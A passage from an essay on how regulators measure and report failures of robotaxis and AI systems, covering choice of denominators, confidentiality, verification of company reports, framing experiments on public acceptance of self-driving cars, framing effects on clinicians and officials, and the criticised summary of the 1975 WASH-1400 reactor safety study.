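A regulator who knew the exposure could tell whether use had doubled, but not whether reported failures had risen because reporting improved or because the system became more dangerous. Nor could the regulator distinguish more use alone from more use of a safer system with better reporting. To make these distinctions, the regulator would also have to estimate how many failures go unreported, for example by comparing company reports with hospital or police records.

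Cars' miles are easy to measure, which is why Santoro considers cars the one field in which the problem largely doesn't exist. But outside California only Waymo makes its miles public, so regulators still lack a denominator for most companies.

In other fields, people first have to agree on what to count. Santoro lists three options for AI in hospitals: every output of the model, every decision a doctor makes with its help, and every patient visit in which it plays any part. If six patients come to harm in a hospital with 2,000 such visits, 10,000 such decisions and 400,000 outputs, the rate is 3 harmed patients per 1,000 visits, 0.6 per 1,000 decisions or 0.015 per 1,000 outputs.

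All three rates are accurate, and a company that wanted a small number would use the last. Anthropic could similarly report the results of its searches as 1 in 47,000 transcripts or 1 in 120 million. This is a good reason for a regulator to choose the denominator before any company reports. For a language model, the most useful denominator is probably the number of tasks in which the failure could have happened, such as those where the model had internet access and permission to run code.

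### Secrecy, honest reporters and overstretched agencies

Companies object that detailed records could reveal trade secrets to competitors. NHTSA lets them claim confidentiality for only three parts of a crash report: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Outsiders lose the most when the written account is withheld, because that is where they would learn, for example, that a car had dragged someone.

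NHTSA receives the full text of companies' reports, including the parts redacted from the public version. It can't pass the confidential parts on to state governments, so California requires companies to send it the complete report. The state can also show a company's safety case to outside experts, who must sign confidentiality agreements. Since access can be limited in these ways, protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to withhold a record from the regulator. Mileage is especially hard to defend as a trade secret because Waymo publishes its own.

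This problem is harder for language models, because their records contain private conversations and sometimes dangerous instructions. But a regulator can calculate a rate without holding millions of chats if it has the number of incidents, the exposure, the rule the developer used to classify incidents, and the right to inspect a sample on the developer's premises.

Another objection is that counting incidents makes the companies that search hardest for them look worse. Anthropic found three of its four hacking cases by searching its own transcripts, and a developer that never searched would have had nothing to report. Robotaxis have a similar disadvantage because their sensors record scrapes that a person might not notice or mention.

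This is a serious problem with raw counts, and calculating a rate doesn't remove it. The best remedy is to compare companies on events that are hard to miss, such as an airbag going off or someone going to hospital, and to use minor incidents only for finding faults. Regulators can also punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself, as they did with Cruise. Prosecutors gave the company credit for its internal investigation and offer to cooperate.

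Someone also has to check the reports, because even basic fields contain errors. NHTSA says that companies have sometimes classified supervised systems as automated, or automated systems as supervised. The agency compares company reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, but it rejected proposals for independent verification, partly because verification would delay the first report of a crash.

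NHTSA could avoid the delay by checking a random sample of reports afterwards. If it examined 300 and found no serious omission, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all reports contained one (by the rule of three). It would still need police or insurance records to find crashes that a company never reported.

Finally, an agency may not have enough people to read what it receives. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, or nearly 40 every working day. IIHS had to sort through 1,692 reports, many of them duplicates, before it could calculate any rates. If regulators asked for every language model incident as well, they could easily miss important ones.

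Regulators can make the records easier to review by collecting fewer of them and in a better form. Calculating a crash rate takes very little work once companies report crashes and miles under the same definitions, and California now requires them to submit both in standard electronic templates. Staff can then spend their time on the few written accounts that describe something new. An official would have needed only a minute or two to understand the dragging in San Francisco from an honest report.

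Regulators can have their own reasons to prefer a flattering summary. NHTSA's framework for automated vehicles aims to put safety first, but also to remove regulatory barriers and bring the vehicles into commercial use. An agency that has promoted a technology may be reluctant to publish a figure that makes it look dangerous. Regulators should therefore publish the crash and mileage data as well as the rates they calculate, so that researchers with no stake in the result can repeat the calculation.

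## Whether framing changes what the public accepts

Once a regulator publishes the number of crashes and miles driven, anyone can state the risk as a percentage, a count or a yearly chance. The choice affects acceptance if it changes people's willingness to ride in self-driving cars or share the road with them. Most experiments on these cars measured how safe people would require them to be, and only a few tested different descriptions of the same risk.

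### Where "4 to 5 times as safe" comes from

The best-known work on whether framing changes what the public accepts is *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, in which Liu, Wang and Vincent report four studies from China and South Korea. In the first, interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and randomly assigned each person a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars. The 1,048 people who gave usable answers read statistics on road deaths, then rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept".

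The questionnaire never asked how much safer a self-driving car should be. Liu and colleagues inferred this from the share of people who found each risk easy to accept or fully acceptable. That share fell steadily as the logarithm of the risk rose. If *X* is the yearly chance of death and *Y* is the share who accept it, the fitted lines for South Korea were

human drivers: *Y* = −0.121 ln *X* − 0.891

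self-driving cars: *Y* = −0.096 ln *X* − 0.752

Setting *Y* to 0.5 gives the risk that half of the respondents would accept. This was about 10 deaths per million people a year for human drivers and about 2.2 for self-driving cars, a ratio of about 4.6. The ratio changes with the share of respondents who must accept the risk.

| Share who accept the risk of death | Ratio in South Korea | Ratio in China |
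| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Average of six levels from 30% to 80% | 5.5 | 4.7 |

A government that wanted four-fifths of the public to accept the car would therefore need it to be much more than "4 to 5 times" as safe. The ratios were mostly lower for less serious harm. For injuries, they averaged 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

The ratio is large partly because acceptance depended only weakly on the stated risk. Making a self-driving car ten times safer would have raised acceptance by only about 22 percentage points in South Korea and 17 in China, so small differences in acceptance correspond to large differences in risk. At one death per 100,000 people a year, about 50% of Koreans would accept human drivers and 35% would accept self-driving cars. In China, the figures were about 37% and 29%. The same answers can be reported as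 "people want self-driving cars to be 4 to 5 times as safe" or as "8 to 15 percentage points fewer people accept the same risk from a self-driving car", which sounds much less demanding.

In China, the researchers also stated the risks per vehicle-kilometre and found a similar gap between the two kinds of car, so the extra safety people wanted didn't depend much on the measure of exposure. That measure can still affect how many people accept a risk, as it did in the 1978 seatbelt experiment.

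Most respondents also rejected the risk of ordinary driving, which is a bigger problem. South Korea had 8.5 road deaths per 100,000 people a year, and on the fitted line only about 24% of the Korean respondents would accept that risk from human drivers. In China, with an estimated 18.8 deaths per 100,000, only about 14% would. Most of those who wouldn't accept the risk presumably travel by road anyway. Human driving would have to be about 8 times safer in South Korea and 90 times safer in China for half of the respondents to accept it.

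Liu and colleagues explain that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they need to get around. American studies since the 1970s have similarly found that people want the risk from motor vehicles to be 5 to 8 times lower. People's survey answers are therefore a poor guide to what they would refuse to use. The ratio between the risks they call acceptable for self-driving and human-driven cars is more informative, because it could still be right if people understated their tolerance for both by the same factor. But if people tolerate human driving because they depend on it, they might come to tolerate self-driving cars for the same reason.

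In the fourth study, 120 young Koreans read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. They accepted its risk about as readily as an earlier group had accepted an average taxi driver's (4.61 against 4.62 on a ten-point scale). Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation of the ratio, but it is fairly weak confirmation because they didn't test whether people would accept a taxi two or three times as safe just as readily, which they might have.

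### Drivers who think they are better than average

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies. In the first, 1,745 people imagined either that Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars or that the companies published safety scores for their human drivers. They then chose the minimum safety they would require to take a ride, from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average.

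The 11% doesn't measure distrust in machines, because slightly fewer people would ride with a human driver who was only 10% safer than average. Yet millions of people ride with drivers who are no safer than that. As in China and South Korea, people asked to name an acceptable risk chose one lower than the risks they already take in daily life.

But when a human driver and a self-driving car were both 75% or 90% safer than average, more people would ride with the human. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does as well as a person or better. Earlier experiments found it in predictions of students' performance and in medical diagnosis. People were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers even slightly, but a robotaxi passenger can't do that.

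The first study also asked people what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. People couldn't rate themselves worse than average on that scale, so the second study, with 896 people, asked for a percentile instead. The median person claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, although only half of drivers can be safer than the median. In both studies, people who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more of a self-driving car.

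Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found the same pattern in an online sample of US drivers. Most wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed their own driving to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow them on public roads. Their standard for public roads matters most to a regulator because it concerns other people's choices as well as their own.

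This belief could explain why a small improvement on the average driver appeals to so few people. Someone who thinks they have 66% fewer accidents than average expects 34 for every 100 the average driver has, while a car 10% safer than average has 90. But the belief can't explain why such a person would refuse a Waymo. With 82% fewer injury crashes, a Waymo would have 18, about half as many as this driver expects to have.

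In their third study, Shariff and colleagues tested whether correcting people's inflated view of their own driving would lower the safety they demand of self-driving cars. In May 2018, they told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves, using driving as one of the examples. The correction lowered people's average rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the safety they demanded of a human driver, but didn't significantly change the safety they demanded of a self-driving car (*p* = 0.16).

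People who overrate their driving also tend to demand more of self-driving cars, but their overconfidence may not be the cause. People who choose high numbers on one slider may simply choose high numbers on the next. Telling people that they overrate their driving seems unlikely to make them accept the cars.

The wording of the questions is also a reason for caution. Shariff and colleagues admit that many people in the first study may have read "10% safer" as a percentile rather than a reduction in accidents. In the second study, the instructions gave examples of lower risks of death, but respondents had to answer with a percentile. One example was also slightly wrong. It stated that a car that was 10% safer would reduce a 1 in 600 lifetime chance of dying in a crash to 1 in 660, but the correct figure is about 1 in 667. Respondents probably find it hard to keep these ways of expressing safety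 apart if researchers do.

### Experiments that changed the description

*Death by automation* (Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020) comes closest to a randomised test of framing. The researchers recruited 412 people around car parks in The Hague and Delft and asked them to choose between transport policies for 2045. Each policy listed the yearly deaths expected from human-driven cars, from technical failures of automated cars and from deliberate misuse such as hacking, along with the time saved on car journeys. They could calculate from these choices how much weight people gave to each kind of death.

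One group read the current Dutch figures, which were 600 deaths a year from human-driven cars and none from automated ones. The other group read an expert's forecast of fewer deaths from human-driven cars and some from automated ones. Both groups then chose between the same policies.

| Cause of death | Extra weight after reading the current figures | Extra weight after reading a forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
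| Technical failure of an automated car | 54% | 12% (not significant) |
| Deliberate misuse of an automated car | 122% | 71% |

In the first group, 100 deaths from technical failures counted as much as 154 deaths from human driving, compared with about 112 in the second group. A death from an automated car seems to stand out more when people compare it with zero. This is a large framing effect, since the policies were identical, although a forecast also gives people new information about what to expect.

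The result has some weaknesses. About 41% of the second group said they hadn't considered the forecast. When Huang and colleagues tested whether higher forecasts reduced the weight more, they found a significant effect only after excluding those people. But if the effect is real, a company could make its cars' crashes seem less serious by publishing a pessimistic forecast first, without making anyone better informed.

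These Dutch respondents also demanded much less than people in China and South Korea. The weights in the first group imply that automated cars would need to cause about 35% fewer deaths than human drivers if the deaths came from technical failures, or 55% fewer if they came from misuse. "4 to 5 times as safe" means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. But an earlier Dutch experiment found weights of about 4 and 5.5. The differences could come from the countries, the samples or the questions. They are too large for a regulator to treat any one of these numbers as the public's safety requirement.

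*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 study in which 406 people saw six descriptions of self-driving cars and said after each how likely they would be to use the car. The table gives the average answers, rescaled to 0–1.

| Order | Content of the description | Willingness to use the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | technical capabilities | 0.49 |
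| 2 | technical capabilities | 0.62 |
| 3 | crashes | 0.38 |
| 4 | crashes | 0.48 |
| 5 | benefits and comparison with human crashes | 0.68 |
| 6 | benefits and comparison with human crashes | 0.69 |

People's stated willingness to use self-driving cars fell by about one step on the original five-point scale when they first read about crashes. It then rose by most of a step when they read about the cars' benefits and how the crashes compared with those of human drivers. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that stated willingness is unstable and depends on how someone describes the cars.

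That is probably true, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the change came from framing. Everyone saw the descriptions in the same order, and each one added facts as well as changing the tone. Willingness also rose by 0.13 between the two neutral descriptions, more than half the size of the fall that followed. People who see a worrying description followed by a reassuring one can also easily guess how the researchers expect their answers to change. The comparison with human drivers may well have reassured people, but a fair test would have shown it to only some of them.

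*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, a 2025 simulator study by Li, Ye and colleagues, found no clear effect of wording. Thirty people, nearly all students, each took 16 simulated drives through fog. Before each drive, they read either that the system had, for example, "a relatively high chance of driving task success" or that it had a relatively low chance of failure. At a junction, the system advised them to brake or go straight on, and they had seven seconds to decide whether to follow the advice.

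Trust averaged 3.47 out of 5 after the positive wording and 3.56 after the negative wording, a small difference in the opposite direction from the usual framing effect and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.092). The wording also made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. The system's actual reliability affected trust far more, with averages of 4.05 among people whose system was always right, 3.40 when it was right 75% of the time, and 3.09 when it was right half the time.

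The study by Li and colleagues had only 30 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also used words instead of numbers, and participants could watch the system succeed or fail. Someone deciding whether to take a first robotaxi ride can rely only on the description, so wording may matter most before people have any experience of the car.

### Dread, control and trust

People may also make such high demands because they care less about the numbers than about who runs the system and whether they chose the risk. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones with similar benefits. Other researchers disputed the number, but Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the seatbelt experiment, found that people see a technology as riskier and less acceptable if it is new, beyond their control or potentially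 catastrophic.

Robotaxis are new, and a fault in their shared software could affect thousands of cars. Pedestrians, unlike riders, don't choose to be exposed to them. On this view, "95% fewer serious crashes" wouldn't reassure a pedestrian who objects to being part of a company's experiment at all.

Lack of control can't be the whole explanation, because a passenger doesn't control an ordinary taxi either. In their second and third studies, Liu and colleagues asked 565 students in China and South Korea to imagine riding in either a human-driven or a self-driving taxi, each as safe as the average human driver. The students still trusted the self-driving taxi less, feared it more and found its risk less acceptable. In the Korean study, they rated their willingness to ride at 4.6 out of 10 for the self-driving taxi and 6.1 for the human-driven one.

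The researchers then estimated how much of each difference was associated with trust and how much with fear. Lower trust accounted for most of the lower acceptance of risk in China, and fear for no detectable part of it. They measured willingness to ride only in South Korea, where fear accounted for about 80% of the gap and trust for about a quarter, with a small remainder in the other direction. So people may agree that a car's risk is acceptable and still not want to ride in it. These estimates are correlational, though, because the researchers didn't vary trust or fear.

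It's also unclear what "trust" means here. People read that a car was as safe as the average driver, then rated how much they trusted its driving performance. Those who gave low ratings may not have believed the safety figure, or may not have cared about it. Someone who doesn't believe a company's figure might accept the same figure from a regulator, but a regulator's backing won't sway someone who doesn't care about numbers. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give everyone the same figure and vary who vouched for it, which none of these experiments did.

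Safety figures do seem to matter, but more for trust than for fear. Trust in the self-driving taxi described as five times as safe was 6.0 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the self-driving taxi of average safety and 6.1 for the human driver. Fear was 5.4 for the safer taxi, 6.4 for the average one and about 3.5 for the human driver. The fivefold improvement in stated safety therefore closed most of the gap in trust but only about a third of the gap in fear. The groups came from separate surveys, so these comparisons are rough.

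The Dutch choices also show that people care about how a death happens. A death from hacking counted for more than a death from a software bug, and both counted for more than a death from human driving. Presenting a crash rate in a different format would not remove that preference. The preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because people may reasonably think that a company or a government has a stronger duty to prevent some kinds of death than others.

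Emphasising safety could backfire. Shariff and colleagues cite research by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff on betrayal aversion, the tendency to react especially badly when something meant to protect people harms them. In one experiment, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of directly causing harm. The second was safer if the harms were equally serious. Similarly, a company that promises its cars will save lives may provoke more anger when one injures someone than a company that promises a convenient ride.

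Reminding people how badly humans drive may not help much. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) analysed a national Pew survey of American adults. People who were more worried about driving in their area rated AI slightly better as a driver compared with humans. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which went along with a lower opinion of AI driving, and the two effects almost cancelled out. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, it can't show whether a company's advertisements about drunk drivers would change people's views.

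Rafe and Das also describe research by Agarwal and De Freitas, who found that people prefer less automation for themselves than for others. The participants thought they were better drivers, not that the technology would work worse in their own car. A person could therefore support robotaxis as a policy but never ride in one.

Many people also don't see human driving as dangerous enough to need replacing. In YouGov's survey *Transportation* (2026), 75% of 2,149 US adults called driving a car very or somewhat safe compared with other ways of getting around. The promise of "safer than a human driver" is less appealing to people who already feel safe.

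### What people tell pollsters and what they do

By 2025, Waymo was reporting that its vehicles had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but polls still showed widespread reluctance. The American motoring organisation AAA found that 13% of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier, and that about six in ten were afraid to (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). Kelley Blue Book, a car-buying guide, noted that trust had been higher in 2022, at 15%. AAA's survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the yearly changes could be partly due to chance.

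The choice of question matters too. According to eDriving, 53% of drivers in the same AAA survey said they wouldn't choose to ride in a robotaxi, which leaves up to 47% who would or weren't sure. A newspaper could accurately report either that only 13% trust the cars or that nearly half haven't ruled out using one.

American opinion seems to have become somewhat more favourable since then. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found in September that 25% of US adults were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars. *Driverless Cars* (2026) found that 32% were in May, a bigger rise than sampling error usually produces. People had seen crash statistics, news stories and the cars themselves in the meantime, so nobody can attribute the rise to any one of them.

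Measures of acceptance can also move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' general impression of Waymo declined during the year while more of them would consider using it. Ardary's *Poll* (2026) reports that a June poll in Texas found support for self-driving vehicles, but also demand for stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. People who give both answers accept the technology but not the current standards and accountability, and better wording of crash rates doesn't address that complaint.

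Britons are more sceptical. In one YouGov survey of 1,000 adults, 79% had little or no trust in driverless taxis, and 85% would choose a human driver if the price and convenience were the same. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy. In London, 29% support introducing the cars and 42% oppose it, according to polling published by the Greater London Authority. The most common concern there, mentioned by 48%, was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies, which an average crash rate hardly addresses.

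Few people have direct experience of driverless cars. A Pew Research Center survey in February 2026 found that 5% of US adults had ridden in one. Batur and Pendyala, who surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March, put the share at about one in fourteen. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used a self-driving ride service, and that most doubted its safety.

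But 5% of the adults in a county of nearly 10 million people is several hundred thousand potential customers. Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and June 2026, so use of the service probably grew much faster than public approval. A robotaxi company can fill its cars while most residents remain sceptical. Ridership is therefore good evidence that some people accept the risk to themselves, but not that their neighbours accept it.

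Some people also don't ride robotaxis for reasons other than risk, such as living outside the service area, owning a car or finding the fare too high. Polls have the opposite problem, because people can say they would never get in without giving anything up. The British respondents who preferred a human driver at the same price might choose differently if the robotaxi were cheaper or arrived sooner.

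Familiarity may increase public acceptance more than any statistic does. In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about autonomous taxis in full operation, about 66% of respondents trusted the technology to be reliable, and more than 76% said that seeing more people use it increased their trust. But people may misjudge what changed their minds, and those who already like the cars may be more likely to notice them.

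### Acceptance is not understanding

A framing can make more people accept a risk without helping them understand it. In medicine, risk reductions were more persuasive when presented in relative rather than absolute terms, but people did not understand them detectably better. The studies of self-driving cars measured acceptance much more often than understanding.

| Study | What it measured | Closest measure of understanding |
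| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | acceptance of stated risks, trust, fear, willingness to ride | none |
| Shariff and colleagues | safety required before taking a ride | people's rating of their own driving |
| Nees | safety required to ride, buy or allow the cars | people's rating of their own driving |
| Huang and colleagues | choices between policies | whether people said they had considered the stated baseline |
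| Tolmeijer and colleagues | stated likelihood of using the car | none |
| Li and colleagues | trust and whether people followed advice | perceived reliability, which can be set against actual reliability |

Only the simulator study compared people's impression of a system with how well it actually worked. Participants judged reliability fairly well, ranking the three systems in the right order with ratings of about 4.3, 3.7 and 3.0 out of 5. But those with the most reliable system reported paying the least attention to the road, and one said she had virtually stopped watching it. More trust can therefore make driving less safe when a system needs a human supervisor, as Tesla's does.

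A change in acceptance is hard to interpret unless the study also measures understanding. If a comparison with human drivers makes people more willing to ride in a self-driving car, they may have correctly learned that the risk is smaller than they thought, or they may now wrongly believe it is zero. Someone who refuses to ride after learning that the yearly chance of a serious crash is about 1 in 7,500 may understand the risk perfectly well and not want to take it.

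A better experiment would randomly assign residents of a city with robotaxis to see the same crash record in one of several forms, such as "95% fewer", "3 crashes instead of 58" or "1 in 10,000 travellers a year instead of 26". It would then ask them to estimate the risk, and offer them a free ride to see who takes it. To reliably detect a rise in acceptance from 30% to 35%, the experiment would need about 1,400 people for each version, which a company or a regulator could easily afford. A regulator should prefer the version that produces the most accurate estimates, even if fewer people take the ride.

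## Whether officials and experts read risk figures better

In most experiments on psychiatrists, doctors, civil servants and elected politicians, the wording of a risk changed what they chose. An official who decides whether robotaxis may operate in a city reads more risk figures than most riders do and probably knows more statistics, but may still be influenced by how a company frames its crashes.

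### Clinicians and doctors

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists estimate how likely a patient is to hurt someone, and their estimates help determine who leaves hospital. Slovic, Peters and colleagues describe an experiment in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* in which such clinicians read another expert's assessment of a patient called Mr. Jones. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those who read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so.

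Follow-up studies suggested the reason was that the percentage made people imagine one person who would probably harm nobody, while the count made them picture violent patients (one wrote of "some guy going crazy and killing someone"). Neither decision is obviously wrong, because reasonable clinicians can disagree about whether 20% is too high. But a hospital that had decided in advance to keep anyone whose risk was above 15%, for example, would have kept Mr. Jones under either description.

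The experts' estimates also depended on the answer scale. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) describes a survey sent to all 1,487 members of a professional association, of whom 409 replied. Clinicians gave lower probabilities when the scale offered more small numbers to choose from. The effect persisted even when they were taught how to make such judgements or asked for counts instead of probabilities. The earlier *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* had also found that forensic clinicians' answers depended on the scale. So a regulator who asks a panel of experts for the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe may get a lower answer by adding "1 in 100,000" and "1 in a million" to the options.

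These results come from volunteers. Slovic and Monahan (2013), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998*, list response rates of 28%, 42.6% and 46.6% for their three surveys, and the clinicians who didn't reply may have been more careful or less careful than those who did. Counts also don't affect every clinician. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating violence risk*, surveyed 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work and found that counts and vivid descriptions of violence made only those who worked in forensic facilities more cautious.

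One would hope for the opposite from experienced professionals. Most studies of the general public have found that people judge a single risk to be about equally large whether it is given as a percentage or as a count. Perhaps the psychologists who see violent patients every day have the most frightening images to draw on. Crash investigators who have watched hours of footage might react the same way, though nobody seems to have tested them.

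The best-known experiment on doctors is *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), by Barbara McNeil and colleagues. They asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with other illnesses to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many people out of 100 would survive each treatment, and others how many would die.

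| Out of 100 people | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Tversky and Kahneman report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that 18% of respondents chose radiation over surgery for lung cancer when they read the outcomes as survival rates, and 44% when they read the same outcomes as death rates. Avoiding a 10% chance of immediate death seems to matter more to people than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%, although the two are equivalent. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients.

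The physicians were choosing for themselves in an imaginary illness, so the experiment doesn't show how they would advise a patient or approve a treatment. The evidence on prescribing is closer to a regulator's work. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* reports that clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as cutting the risk of death by 50% than one described as cutting it from 2% to 1%. Both descriptions can fit the same drug. *What do we know about communicating risk* concludes from several studies that relative figures influence professionals' decisions much more than absolute ones do. So "95% fewer serious crashes" may impress an official for the same reason it impresses a rider.

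Misreading a risk doesn't always change the decision, however. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* summarises a 2019 study of 155 former jurors, who are not experts but had made official decisions. Those given a category label without numbers for a defendant's risk of violence greatly overestimated the risk, but their sentencing and release decisions did not differ from other jurors'. A regulator could similarly misjudge what a developer means by "low" and still reach the same decision, though partly by luck.

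### Civil servants and politicians

In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) ran the largest test on people who advise governments, surveying 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development (DfID). Among other things, they asked which of two treatments health authorities should use against a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One treatment had a certain result, while the other had a one-third chance of complete success and a two-thirds chance of complete failure.

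Half the staff read that the first treatment would save 4,000 people, and the other half read that 8,000 people would die with it. The second treatment was a gamble with the same average result, a one-third chance of saving all 12,000 people. Of the 1,314 staff who read about lives saved, 22% preferred the gamble, compared with 65% of the 1,277 who read about deaths. In the original experiment on students, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, the figures were 28% and 78%.

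Part of the gap may come from the wording. The first version left out that the other 8,000 people would die, so someone could read it as "at least 4,000 saved", which would be a good reason to choose the certain result. Banuri and colleagues argue that the omission should, if anything, have made the gap smaller. Even if misunderstanding explains some of the effect, officials can misunderstand a company's summary in the same way.

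Suppose a regulator must choose between a speed limit that is sure to prevent some robotaxi injuries and a new software release that might prevent either all such injuries or none. Judging by the staff's answers, the regulator would be more likely to choose the software if the options were described by how many people would be hurt rather than how many would be spared.

Discussing the question with a colleague didn't help. Banuri and colleagues asked 81 DfID staff at a retreat for economists to answer alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Those who read about deaths were 17% more likely to choose the gamble when answering alone, and the gap was slightly larger when they answered in pairs. This is weak evidence, because with about 40 people per version, a gap of that size could be chance.

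Another part of the survey casts more doubt on the idea that regulators only need the raw records. The staff read a table of counts and had to decide which conclusion it supported. Some saw a table about a skin cream, while others saw one about whether the incomes of the poorest rose or fell in places that increased the minimum wage.

The researchers chose the numbers so that the obvious shortcut gave the wrong answer. The table below has the same structure, with invented figures.

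| | Incomes of the poorest rose | Incomes of the poorest fell | Share that rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raised the minimum wage | 220 places | 80 places | 73% |
| Did not raise it | 110 places | 20 places | 85% |

Incomes rose more often where the minimum wage stayed the same, even though the 220 stands out. The staff saw only the counts and had to work out the last column themselves. About 65% got the skin cream question right, but only 45% got the minimum wage question right, which is worse than guessing.

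Their political views explain some of the errors. When the data showed incomes falling after a rise in the minimum wage, the staff who most strongly favoured equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than colleagues with neutral views. When the data showed incomes rising, those who most strongly favoured income differences were 7.2 points less likely to answer correctly. An official who has spent years promoting or opposing driverless cars may make similar mistakes with a table of crashes and miles driven.

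Staff with economics degrees and those who did better on a short reasoning test were more often right about the counts. This suggests that experts calculate better than other people but aren't much better at resisting the effect of framing when no calculation is needed.

Elected politicians seem no less susceptible. In 2018, Lior Sheffer and colleagues published experiments on sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on how the choice was framed, and they were more inclined than ordinary citizens to persist with a failing policy because of what they had already spent on it. None of these experiments was about AI, and nobody seems to have published one in which regulators read the same crash record or system card in two forms.

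Tversky and Kahneman observe that framing would not affect choices if everyone converted each description of a risk into one standard form before deciding. We make this kind of correction automatically when we look at things, so a white circle looks round and white even from an angle in dim light, but we don't do it with risks. An agency could do it routinely by having staff convert each company's figures into the same rates and ranges before anyone senior reads them. The standard form would still be a frame and might favour caution or approval, but any bias would be the same for every company.

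Regulators can demand records, employ people to analyse them and take weeks over a decision, which a member of the public usually can't do. These are reasons to give regulators more information than the public, even if they are no better at reading risk figures.

### The reactor safety study

The US nuclear regulator once had to take back an overly favorable summary of risk. In October 1975, it published the Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400. There was no record of severe reactor accidents to count, so WASH-1400 used probabilistic risk assessment, starting from how often pumps, valves and people fail.

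According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979), the press release called the risk "very low compared with other natural and man-made risks". It stated that fatal accidents at nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely than fatal accidents from other human activities, and that a person living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of being killed by a reactor accident. The quoted passages did not indicate how far wrong these numbers could be.

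The estimates could have been very wrong. The press release also discussed an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor per year. American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 300 reactor-years in total by then. Even if no such accident had happened, the rule of three could only have put the rate below about 1 in 100 per reactor-year, so the remaining factor of 10,000 came from calculation.

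Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear energy, wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In July 1977, the NRC set up a seven-person review group, headed by the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978.

Lewis's group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the stated margins of error were generally "greatly understated". There was often too little data, and some of the statistical methods were questionable. The engineers also couldn't quantify common cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. If two pumps each fail 1 time in 1,000 independently, both fail together 1 time in a million. But if floods cause a tenth of each pump's failures and always stop both pumps, both fail together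 about 1 time in 10,000.

If the study's figures could have been wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the "1 in 5 billion" risk could have been anywhere from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 500 billion, and "10,000 times less likely" could have been anywhere from 100 to a million times. Nuclear power would still be the safer activity, so the study's conclusion could have been right even if its figures were unreliable.

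The group was harsher about the executive summary, which it called "a poor description of the contents of the report". The summary didn't convey the full consequences of an accident or the uncertainty of the probabilities, and it left readers with a more favourable impression of reactors than the study justified. The group said the study itself did make clear that consequences other than early deaths were important. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, rather than a summary of the report.

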